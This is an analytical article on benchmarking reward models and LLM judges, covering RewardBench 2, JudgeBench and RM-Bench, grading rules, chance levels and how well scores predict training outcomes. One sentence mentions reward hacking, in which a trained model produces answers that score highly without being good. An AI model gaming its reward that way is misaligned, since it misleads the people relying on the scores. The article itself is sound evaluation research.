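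Newer papers score RewardBench 2 in different ways, so their results are not always comparable. When an LLM judge gives the right answer and one wrong answer the same top rating, the official rule awards half a point, while *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) awards nothing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge compare the right answer with each of the three wrong ones in both orders, and counts a win only if the right answer beats all three. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) scores the three comparisons as separate questions, so a judge that prefers one of the wrong answers can still get two-thirds of the credit, and random guessing scores 50%. A score of 80% under this rule could easily be a worse result than 70% under the official one.

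### Does a higher score mean better best-of-N choices?

A benchmark is most useful if it saves developers from having to try out every reward model. To test this for best-of-N sampling, Malik and colleagues took 113 reward models with widely varying scores. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to generate 16 answers to each question from seven public tests, which covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and general chat. The team then used each reward model to choose one answer per question, and scored only the chosen answers.

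The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. A straight line therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the average results.

The correlations for individual domains mostly made sense. Factuality scores correlated most strongly with the results, and Math scores predicted performance on the mathematics and coding tests particularly well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests requires the skills they measure.

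The 0.87 correlation is less useful to a developer choosing between two good reward models, because correlations tend to be high when a sample runs from terrible to excellent. Among the 17 reward models for which the paper lists both a benchmark score and a best-of-16 result, the correlation is 0.92. The team deliberately made three of these models bad by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in their training data, and without those three the correlation drops to about 0.66. One reward model with a benchmark score of 66.7 produced a best-of-16 average of 50.0, while another with a score of 55.6 produced 51.5. RewardBench 2 can rule out poor candidates, but a gap of a few points, or sometimes even ten, doesn't establish which of two decent reward models will pick better responses.

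The experiment also needed a fairly weak model to write the answers. When the team tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference. Developers who use best-of-N sampling with a strong model on easy questions would have the same problem, so a better reward model might improve their results by almost nothing.

### Does a higher score mean better training?

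Reward models are also used to train language models. Malik and colleagues tested this use with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. PPO changes the language model in small steps, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The team ran this training with 17 reward models, starting each time from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before the training. For comparison, a version trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The table shows seven of the 17 runs.

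| Starting point and training data of the reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, Ai2 and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu, Ai2 data | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu, Ai2 data | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu, Ai2 data with swapped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu, Ai2 data with swapped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
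| Llama 3.1 Instruct, Ai2 and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine of the reward models were closely related to the model being trained and had learned from the same kinds of prompts that PPO used. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best result came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine. Reward models with swapped labels scored below this range and produced clearly worse results, so a very low benchmark score was still a rough sign of a poor reward model.

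The reward model in the table's last run, built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, had the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 and was the best at choosing among finished answers. But training the Tülu model with it raised that model's average by less than half a point. Two other reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct did only slightly better. The gains were this small even though the Llama and Tülu models share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in the later training that turned it into an assistant.

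Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model also lowered scores somewhat. Two reward models that shared the Tülu model's lineage but were trained only on Skywork's data brought its score to 57.0 and 58.5. The same gap appeared when the team repeated the runs with the Llama reward models under a weaker penalty. Older benchmarks would not have predicted this gap either. The three Llama reward models scored about 89 on the first RewardBench, higher than any of the nine reward models that trained the Tülu model well.

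Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to copy the data and training settings of the top reward model on the leaderboard and apply them to their own model, rather than download the top model itself. This takes more work than using a finished reward model, but developers can still use the leaderboard to find training recipes worth copying.

### Why accuracy can miss what training needs

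Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO also responds to their size. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Noam Razin and others, 2025), which found that training also depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers the model being trained writes to the same prompt.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the model in training writes four answers. One reward model scores them 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, from best to worst, which is a perfect ranking. Another scores them 4, 1, 2 and 0, so it has the two middle answers in the wrong order. In theory, PPO with a penalty of size β ends at a model for which

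$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05. With the perfect ranking, the best and worst answers differ by 0.03, so even unlimited training would make the best answer only about 1.8 times as likely as before, relative to the worst. The other reward model pushes so hard towards the best answer that the limit hardly matters. Real training stops well short of either limit, but it also moves more slowly when the scores are almost equal. Rescaling the scores can correct some of this, though it also magnifies any noise in them.

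How much a reward model's scores vary depends on which language model wrote the answers. It may separate one model's answers sharply and give another's nearly the same score. RewardBench 2 measures accuracy on a fixed mixture of answers from 20 models, whereas PPO uses answers from one model, and those answers change during training. This may partly explain why ancestry mattered so much, although the PPO experiment does not separate it from other explanations, such as a reward model's tendency to score its own family's style higher. Training can also lead a model to produce answers that score highly without being good, which is known as reward hacking. A benchmark with fixed answers cannot include the ones that a model produces later.

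Even for best-of-N sampling, a judge with a respectable-looking score can choose poorly if the score measures the wrong thing. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate answers to 5,000 prompts from Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when it had to choose among four answers to the same prompt, it picked the best one only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

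This happened because most of the variation in the scores was between prompts. Every model answers some prompts well and others poorly, so a judge that gives higher ratings to answers to the first kind will agree with the reference scores overall. That doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different ratings, so two-thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that rates all four the same has to choose at random, so the answer it picks has an average quality of 0.74.

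Comparing answers directly recovered some of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible improvement when it rated the answers separately and 61% when it saw them together. However, 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the task easier, and the gain did not always appear when there were four answers to choose from. Forcing the ratings onto a 20-step scale hardly changed the results, so coarse ratings were not the whole problem.

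These findings do not count directly against RewardBench 2, because its main score already measures what Landesberg asks for, which is how often a judge finds the best answer to a given prompt. Its half points for ties also match what random choice would earn. But the study shows that the benchmark still differs from real use. RewardBench 2 counts every error equally, even though a judge that picks an answer worth 0.89 over one worth 0.90 loses almost nothing. It also guarantees one right answer and three wrong ones, while 16 real answers may all be right, all be wrong or differ only slightly. A reward model could do well on the benchmark's clear-cut sets and still be poor at these finer choices.

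### Is accuracy necessary but not sufficient?

Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to succeed in RLHF. Their results support one of these two claims more strongly than the other.

The reward model with the highest score of the 17 barely improved the Tülu model it was used to train. This is strong evidence that accuracy alone is not enough when training that Tülu model, but every run started from it and used the same algorithm. The claim would look much weaker if high-scoring reward models from other families trained a range of other models well, because the failure would then seem specific to Tülu or the training settings.

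The evidence that accuracy is necessary is weaker. It comes from three reward models, all of which scored badly because the team had swapped their training labels. Such models have learned to prefer worse answers, which is different from being unable to tell answers apart. Even so, the one that scored 42.0 improved the Tülu model by more than two points, and a score of 49.8 was enough for the full benefit. If accuracy is necessary, the required level seems to be low. The claim that it is necessary would be false if a reward model that scored near 25% for ordinary reasons, such as small size or little data, still trained a model to about 60.

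Wang and colleagues report that their new reward model matches or beats comparable ones on RewardBench 2 and four other benchmarks, and that using it in RLHF improved the trained model. A single success like this is weak evidence on whether benchmark accuracy is sufficient for good RLHF results or only helpful, because we would expect it in either case. A more informative experiment would pair each of many reward models with several starting models from different families, and check whether the benchmark's ranking holds within each family.

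## What does JudgeBench test, and how far above guessing are its scores?

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one when the question is hard and both answers read equally well. Tan and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Washington University in St. Louis released it in October 2024. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored 56.6%, which they described as just slightly better than random guessing. That description assumes guessing scores 50%, but most kinds of guessing score less under JudgeBench's strict grading. The best judges of 2026 score above 90%.

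### How the pairs are made

Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should check first whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then how well it is written. If a user asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. JudgeBench focuses on correctness, which hurried human voters judge least reliably.

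The team started with difficult questions whose answers a program can check.

| Category | Source of the questions | Typical question | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | University-level multiple choice, up to ten options | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | Logic puzzles | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | Competition problems | 56 | 34 |
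| Coding | LiveCodeBench | Programming contest tasks | 42 | 31 |
| Total | | | 350 | 270 |

For the main set of 350 pairs, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked every attempt. The team kept a question only if GPT-4o got it right at least once and wrong at least once. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, only 347 passed this filter, and the team drew 11 pairs from each of 14 subjects. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones.

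The next step was to remove grading errors caused by formatting. A program that looks for "The answer is (D)" may fail a correct solution that states its answer differently. Some pairs would then have contained two correct answers, and a judge could have picked the "right" one by its tidier ending. To prevent this, the team also had GPT-4o-mini grade each attempt and dropped those it graded differently from the program. They then paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one.

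In an invented example, a question asks for the final temperature of a gas and offers ten options. Two answers set out the same equations under the same headings, but one has a sign error in the fourth line and reaches option F instead of D. A judge has to find the error or work out the temperature itself.

The same model wrote both answers in each JudgeBench pair. This mostly removes the differences in style that a judge could use to pick out a stronger model's answer, as reward models may have done on RewardBench's maths pairs. It also stops a judge from favouring its own answer over another model's. A preference for long answers doesn't help either, because the correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

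JudgeBench's labels depend on the final answer, not on the reasoning behind it. On multiple-choice questions, faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right option, and a judge that rejected such an answer for its reasoning would be marked wrong.

The set is also small, so a score of about 60% has a sampling error of roughly 2.6 points in either direction. To check whether this matters, Tan and colleagues expanded the knowledge category from 154 to 770 pairs and retested six models. Some scores moved by about four points, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

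### What guessing earns

In both-order grading, an LLM judge sees each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. It gets the pair right if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and two ties count as errors.

Take a judge that knows nothing and never declares a tie. If it picks the same answer in both orders on a share *s* of the pairs, half of those picks will be right by luck, and it gets nothing for the other pairs:

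$$\text{chance level} = \frac{s}{2}$$

The formula gives the same chance levels as the first section: 25% for a judge that guesses separately each time (*s* = 0.5), 0% for one that always picks the answer shown first (*s* = 0), and 50% for one that guesses once and keeps the same answer after the swap (*s* = 1). A scalar reward model that scores at random also gets 50%, because it gives an answer the same score in either position.

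Allowing ties can raise the score a judge gets by guessing. A judge that chooses "first", "second" or "tie" with equal probability has nine equally likely combinations of two verdicts. Three of them count as right, so it scores 33%.

Tan and colleagues compare every judge with 50%, so they say that most specially trained judges did worse than random. One of these, AutoJ, scored 36.6%. Its verdicts were contradictory on 153 pairs, but it was right on about 128 of the other 197, or 65% (the count is approximate because a few verdicts were ties). AutoJ was clearly better than guessing, but too inconsistent to be of much use.

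Some very low scores reflect a judge's bias toward one verdict more than its ability. Mistral-7B with a plain prompt picked the first answer in 624 of 700 showings and scored 7.4%. With a longer prompt that allowed ties, it chose a tie in 618 showings and scored 6.6%.

### Is GPT-4o barely better than guessing?

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a prompt that asked only for a verdict and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself before analysing the two candidate answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar 55.6% for GPT-4o on the same 350 pairs.

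These scores mean different things depending on what GPT-4o did when it didn't know the answer. The table applies the simple model from the first section, in which a judge knows some answers and guesses the rest.

| Prompt | Score | Share of answers known if it repeats its guess after the swap | Share known if it guesses afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.9% | 2% | 34% |
| Arena-Hard | 56.6% | 13% | 42% |

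The true figure probably lies between the two columns. When a judge contradicts itself, one of its two verdicts is right. So if it never declares a tie, its accuracy with one verdict per pair, averaged over the two orders, equals its both-order score plus half the share of pairs on which it contradicts itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured GPT-4o at 66.7% with one verdict per pair. Combined with its both-order score of 56.6%, that implies that it contradicted itself on about 20% of the pairs, which puts the chance level at about 40%, half of the remaining share. This is a rough estimate, because the two tests used different prompts and the Arena-Hard prompt allows ties, but it suggests that GPT-4o was right on about 70% of the pairs where it gave a stable verdict.

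"Just slightly better than random guessing" is therefore too harsh, at least for the longer prompt. GPT-4o got 198 of 350 pairs right, which is about 2.5 standard errors above chance even against a 50% baseline. It was still a poor judge of these pairs, and the grading rule wasn't the only reason. Tan and colleagues ran five models on several older tests for judges under the same both-order rule, and the best model scored lower on JudgeBench than on any of the older tests.

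### Do reward models beat LLM judges?

The five reward models in the JudgeBench paper scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally do better than LLM judges, and that Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3%.

However, the test differs for the two kinds of system. A reward model's verdict can't change when the responses are swapped, so it never loses points for inconsistency. Under the same simple model of guessing, a reward model that scores 64.3% judges 29% of pairs without guessing. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share is between 29% and 52%, depending on how it guesses on the rest.

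Skywork trained both a reward model and an LLM judge from Llama 3.1 8B, which allows a closer comparison. The reward model scored 62.3% and the judge 53.4%, but the judge got credit only for pairs it judged correctly in both orders. It did so on 187 pairs, was wrong in both orders on 97, and was right in only one order on 66. Its average accuracy in a single order was therefore 62.9%, slightly above the reward model's. By the same calculation, Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge rises from 57.4% to 66.6%, higher than any of the five reward models.

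The results do support the paper's claim that special training can make a small model much better at judging a stronger model's answers. Under the same grading rule, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 53.4%, while the Llama model it came from scored 40.9%.

The reward models did worst on code. Four of the five got 21 of the 42 coding pairs right, the number expected from random guessing, and the fifth got 23. RewardBench's code pairs had been easy for many reward models, but the two programs in those pairs are often identical except for one wrong token. A JudgeBench coding pair contains two separate attempts by GPT-4o at a contest problem, and the incorrect one may fail only on an unusual input.

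### How reasoning models raised the scores

The largest gains of late 2024 and early 2025 came from models that reason at length before they answer. All the judges in this table used the Arena-Hard prompt.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
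| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

OpenAI's o3-mini shows the effect of reasoning most directly, because users can set how much it reasons. It scored 70.6% on low effort, 76.6% on medium and 80.9% on high. On the logic puzzles alone, its score rose from 69.4% on low to 86.7% on medium.

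Scores on knowledge questions improved much less. The same step left o3-mini's score practically unchanged, at 63.0% and 62.3%, and high effort raised it only to 67.5%. Extra thinking can help a model find a contradiction in a puzzle or a bug in a program, but it cannot supply a fact about law or chemistry that the model never learned. Knowledge questions make up 44% of the pairs, so they accounted for most of o3-mini's remaining errors.

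### Is judging easier than solving?

Checking a solution ought to be easier than finding one, since the judge is shown the correct answer and only has to choose it. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking four models to solve the questions themselves.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
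| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper seems to have swapped Llama's solving scores for maths and reasoning. Its maths figure of 63.27% does not correspond to any whole number out of 56 questions, but it is exactly 62 out of 98. The table corrects this.)

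The overall scores for solving and judging are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. The Arena-Hard prompt may produce some of this agreement, because a judge that writes its own answer first can pick the candidate that matches it. If its answer is wrong in the same way as the incorrect candidate, it will pick that candidate, and its judging score will be close to its solving score.

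Four models are also a small sample, and the filter partly determines GPT-4o's result. The set contains only questions that GPT-4o gets right on some attempts but not others, so we expect it to solve roughly half of them on a new attempt.

All four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, but worse at judging code than at writing it. When two maths solutions disagree, a judge can see where to look for the error. A model writing code can choose a method it handles well, while a judge has to find a fault in someone else's method without running the program.

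Running the program has not given judges a clear advantage so far. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) compares small judges that use tools or divide the work among several models with judges that only reason. The best tool-using judge, TIR-Judge-8B, scored 66.7% on JudgeBench and 70.7% on its coding pairs. RM-R1, a reasoning judge of similar size, scored 67.7% and 71.4% without tools.

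### Why judges do worse on their own answers

When GPT-4o writes every answer, the filter keeps only the questions on which GPT-4o is unreliable, which is a problem when GPT-4o is also the judge. Tan and colleagues therefore built the second set of 270 pairs from answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Judge | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
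| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude leads by almost eight points on GPT-4o's answers and trails by nine on its own. The Claude set's larger share of knowledge questions explains little of this reversal. If Claude had kept its accuracy in each category, the different mix would have lowered its score by only about half a point.

Two effects are at work. Claude's pairs seem to be harder for everyone, since even GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on its own. Tan and colleagues suggest that Claude, as the stronger reasoner, writes wrong answers that are harder to spot. Each judge also does worse on questions that its own failures helped to select. Suppose that Claude's pairs are harder by *d* points, and that judging their own answers costs Claude and GPT-4o $p_C$ and $p_G$ points. Then

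$$d + p_C = 19.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad d - p_G = 2.7$$

so the two penalties add up to 16.8 points, with a standard error of around 6. If they are equal, each is about 8 points. Without its penalty, GPT-4o would have scored about 65% on the main set, level with Claude. Claude's lead in the original results may therefore come entirely from the choice of GPT-4o as the writer.

This penalty arises because a misunderstanding that led a model to write a wrong answer can also lead it to accept that answer as a judge. It differs from the familiar concern that models favour their own work. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a general bias towards its own style would not favour either one.

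The team's public dataset, posted on Hugging Face under the account ScalerLab, contains all 620 pairs, and some later papers use all of them. Combining the two sets spreads the disadvantage more evenly but changes the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be almost tied on all 620 pairs, at 55.8% and 55.4%, whereas Claude would be well ahead on the 350 GPT-4o pairs alone.

### Is JudgeBench still hard?

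JudgeBench is no longer hard for the strongest models. Norman and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6, which leaves only about 15 errors, so a handful of bad labels could hide real differences between the best judges.

Open models have also done well. In *Open Rubric System*, a judge lists the differences between two answers, turns them into weighted criteria, and compares the answers on each one. This method scored 93.3% with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The paper also lists a small scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 80.0%, far above the 59% to 64% scored by the reward models that Tan and colleagues tested.

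A better prompt can raise an older model's score considerably. In *RTLC*, Morandi (2026) raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 64.6% to 74.0% by telling it to explain the topic to a beginner, look for gaps in the explanation, and only then choose. A majority vote over ten such attempts reached 77.7%, and having the model read and criticise all ten before deciding reached 78.6%.

Most small judges still make many errors on JudgeBench. In *JudgePanel* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate a discussion among several judges. It judged 74.5% of pairs correctly when it gave one verdict per pair, but only 68.0% when it had to be right with the two answers shown in either order. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on well-argued verdicts scored 52.0% when it had to be right in both orders.

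| Judge | Grading rule | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One verdict per pair | 95.6% | Norman and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b with generated criteria | Both orders must agree | 93.3% | *Open Rubric System* |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | One verdict per pair | 81.2% | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ten attempts and a critique | One verdict per pair | 78.6% | Morandi |
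| JudgePanel, 14 billion parameters | One verdict per pair | 74.5% | Qian and colleagues |
| JudgePanel, 14 billion parameters | Right in both orders | 68.0% | Qian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B trained on well-argued verdicts | Right in both orders | 52.0% | *Judging the Justification* |

These figures do not form a single ranking. The grading rule alone can change a judge's score substantially. Qian and colleagues scored the same judges on the same 620 pairs in two ways. Llama 3.3 70B got 63.1% with one verdict per pair and 46.9% when it had to pick the correct response in both orders. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 67.1% and 53.0%. Comparing one judge's first figure with another's second could make a change of rule look like a difference in skill.

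Scores also depend on how contradictory verdicts are counted. *Open Rubric System* labels them "Same", and its scores follow JudgeBench's rule only if "Same" counts as an error. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge scores 53.4%, but it would score 62.9% if contradictions got half credit and 65.8% if those pairs were left out.

A difference of this kind might partly explain why *Open Rubric System* reports 89.5% for Qwen3-8B without any training as a judge, while *Judging the Justification* reports 52.0% for the same base model after training. But half credit for contradictions could raise 52% to at most 76%, still well below 89.5%. Unless *Open Rubric System* left out contradictory pairs, the prompt or the amount of reasoning must account for much of the difference. The 89.5% is therefore weak evidence that JudgeBench has become easy for small models in general.

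Scores in the same table can be averaged in different ways. *Judging the Justification* lists GPT-4o at 59.8%, the plain mean of its four category scores, but lists the paper's own Qwen3 model at 52.0%, an average that counts every pair equally. GPT-4o gets 56.6% by that second method, so it leads by 4.6 points, not 7.8. You et al. describe JudgeBench as having 620 pairs, but RM-R1's scores in their table are consistent only with the 350-pair set.

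Some of the improvement since 2024 may also come from newer models having seen the questions and their solutions during training, which would make the correct answers easy to recognise. LiveBench regularly publishes new questions to prevent this, but JudgeBench uses a fixed selection that has been public since October 2024. The steady gains from longer reasoning in early 2025 suggest that much of the progress is real, but measuring how much would require a new set of pairs.

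The same pipeline could produce such a set from newer questions and a stronger model's mistakes. Other kinds of work are already harder for judges. On *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests whether judges can assess how AI agents use software tools, every judge levelled off at 77% to 82% on the hard items when it had no reference answer.

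## Do the same judges lead on easy and hard sets?

Strong judges usually beat weak ones on both easy and hard sets, but the order among the strong judges often changes. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on both RewardBench and JudgeBench. Thirteen scored above 91% on RewardBench, and the same thirteen scored above 79% on JudgeBench. Within that group, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from joint second on RewardBench to ninth on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from twelfth to fourth.

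The rank correlation between the two sets, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means unrelated orders, is about 0.88 across all 21 judges but only 0.56 among the top thirteen. Those thirteen score within 4 points of each other on RewardBench but span 17 points on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is no longer the harder set for the very best judges, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% on it and 95.6% on RewardBench.

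### Which gaps are larger than chance?

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges on both sets as part of a study of confidence. The J1 models in the paper's table are Llama and Qwen models with extra training as judges.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 94.4% | 66.9% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-32B | 93.8% | 79.7% |
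| gpt-oss-20b | 92.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama-70B | 89.0% | 64.4% |
| J1-Llama-8B | 84.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-8B | 74.3% | 54.9% |
| Llama Scout | 62.1% | 57.8% |

J1-Llama-70B leads Qwen-32B by 0.6 points on RewardBench and trails it by 12.8 on JudgeBench. To see whether luck could produce such gaps, we can compare them with their standard error. For two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ pairs each, it is

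$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.6 points, so the gap on RewardBench is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The JudgeBench set has 620 pairs and a standard error of 2.5 points, so its gap is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance. The formula assumes the two judges judged different pairs, but they judged the same ones and probably share many errors, which would make the true standard errors somewhat smaller.

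Judge training also looks much more effective on RewardBench than on JudgeBench. It raised Llama-8B's score by 10 points on RewardBench but left it unchanged at 54.9% on JudgeBench. With a standard error of 2.8 points, the JudgeBench result rules out a 10-point gain but not a small one. For Llama-70B, training removed almost half of the errors on RewardBench but added only 2.5 points on JudgeBench, which is less than one standard error.

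The prompts differed too. The Llama judges named the better answer, while the Qwen judges scored each answer from 0 to 10. This may explain part of the gap between the two families, but not the effect of training, because each J1 model used the same format as the model it was trained from.

### How a ceiling squeezes differences

J1-Llama-70B is wrong on 5.6% of RewardBench pairs, so even a perfect judge could lead it by only 5.6 points. It is wrong on 33.1% of JudgeBench pairs, so a better judge could lead it by much more there. A judge that made half as many errors on each set would lead it by about 3 points on RewardBench and 17 on JudgeBench.

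Real differences between judges look small on RewardBench because scores are bunched near the top, but with 3,000 pairs they can sometimes still be detected. J1-Llama-70B gets about 167 pairs wrong on RewardBench and about 205 on JudgeBench, so a halving of its errors would be about equally easy to detect on either set.

We can therefore estimate how much a ceiling alone would shrink the gap between Qwen-32B and J1-Llama-70B. A common method is to compare the judges' odds, the number of right verdicts for each wrong one, and assume that their ratio is the same on both sets. On JudgeBench the odds are 3.9 for Qwen-32B and 2.0 for J1-Llama-70B, a ratio of 1.94. J1-Llama-70B's odds on RewardBench are 16.9. If Qwen-32B's odds there were 1.94 times as high, it would score 97.0% and lead by 2.6 points, or about five standard errors.

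In fact, it trails by 0.6 points. Wrong labels could shrink the expected lead further, since even a good judge can't score 100% on a set that contains them. But if 3% of RewardBench's labels were wrong, the expected lead would still be about 1.2 points. Unless odds are a poor way to predict the lead, the two sets must differ in something besides difficulty.

### When the hard set separates judges less well

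Scores can also bunch together near chance. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested several judges on the same benchmarks. Its main subject, CLM, is an open model that picks an answer by comparing numerical representations of the text. The table also includes RM-Bench, which tests judges on subtle errors while varying the style.

| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, as pairs | RewardBench 2, four answers | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
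|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 97.6% | 95.0% | 87.6% | 92.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.8% | 82.7% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 75.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| CLM | 54.9% | 59.3% | 35.1% | 50.8% | 47.5% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 44.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen3-32B leads Qwen3-8B by 9 points on RewardBench and by 0.4 points on JudgeBench. The first gap is more than seven standard errors, and the second is practically zero. Both models had to answer within 64 tokens, which left almost no room to reason, and neither could do well on JudgeBench without reasoning. RewardBench, the easier set, is therefore more useful for choosing between these two judges.

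The four judges rank in the same order on all five tests. Skywork's reward model leads Qwen3-32B by at least 10 points on each, so neither a ceiling effect nor sampling error could easily reverse their order. The rule that picks the longer answer scores below 50% on every set of pairs, so a simple preference for length cannot explain why RewardBench is easy.

### Subtle errors and changes of style

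*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) changes how hard the comparison is while keeping the same questions. It uses 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, maths and code. GPT-4o wrote all the right answers and most of the wrong ones. For chat, the team had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a good answer. For maths and code, they sampled it repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution. An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers for the safety section.

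One prompt asks about Schrödinger's cat. The wrong answer differs from the right one only in replacing "quantum superposition" with "quantum entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy comparisons, the right answer is more elaborate than the wrong one. In the normal ones, both have the same style, and in the hard ones, the wrong answer is more elaborate.

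| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The judges' ranking on the easy comparisons is exactly reversed on the hard ones. Among the 20 best models in the 2024 paper, the five most accurate on the easy comparisons all scored below 50% on the hard ones. All three columns have the same subjects, labels and source of answers, so none of these can explain the reversal.

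But the difficulty here comes from the style of the answers. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR average almost the same across the easy and hard columns, about 63%, and they differ by only two points when the styles match. BTRM-Qwen2-7B seems to score elaborate answers higher, which raises its accuracy when the right answer is the elaborate one and lowers it when the wrong answer is. The reversal mostly reflects this bias, so it is weak evidence of which model is better at finding errors.

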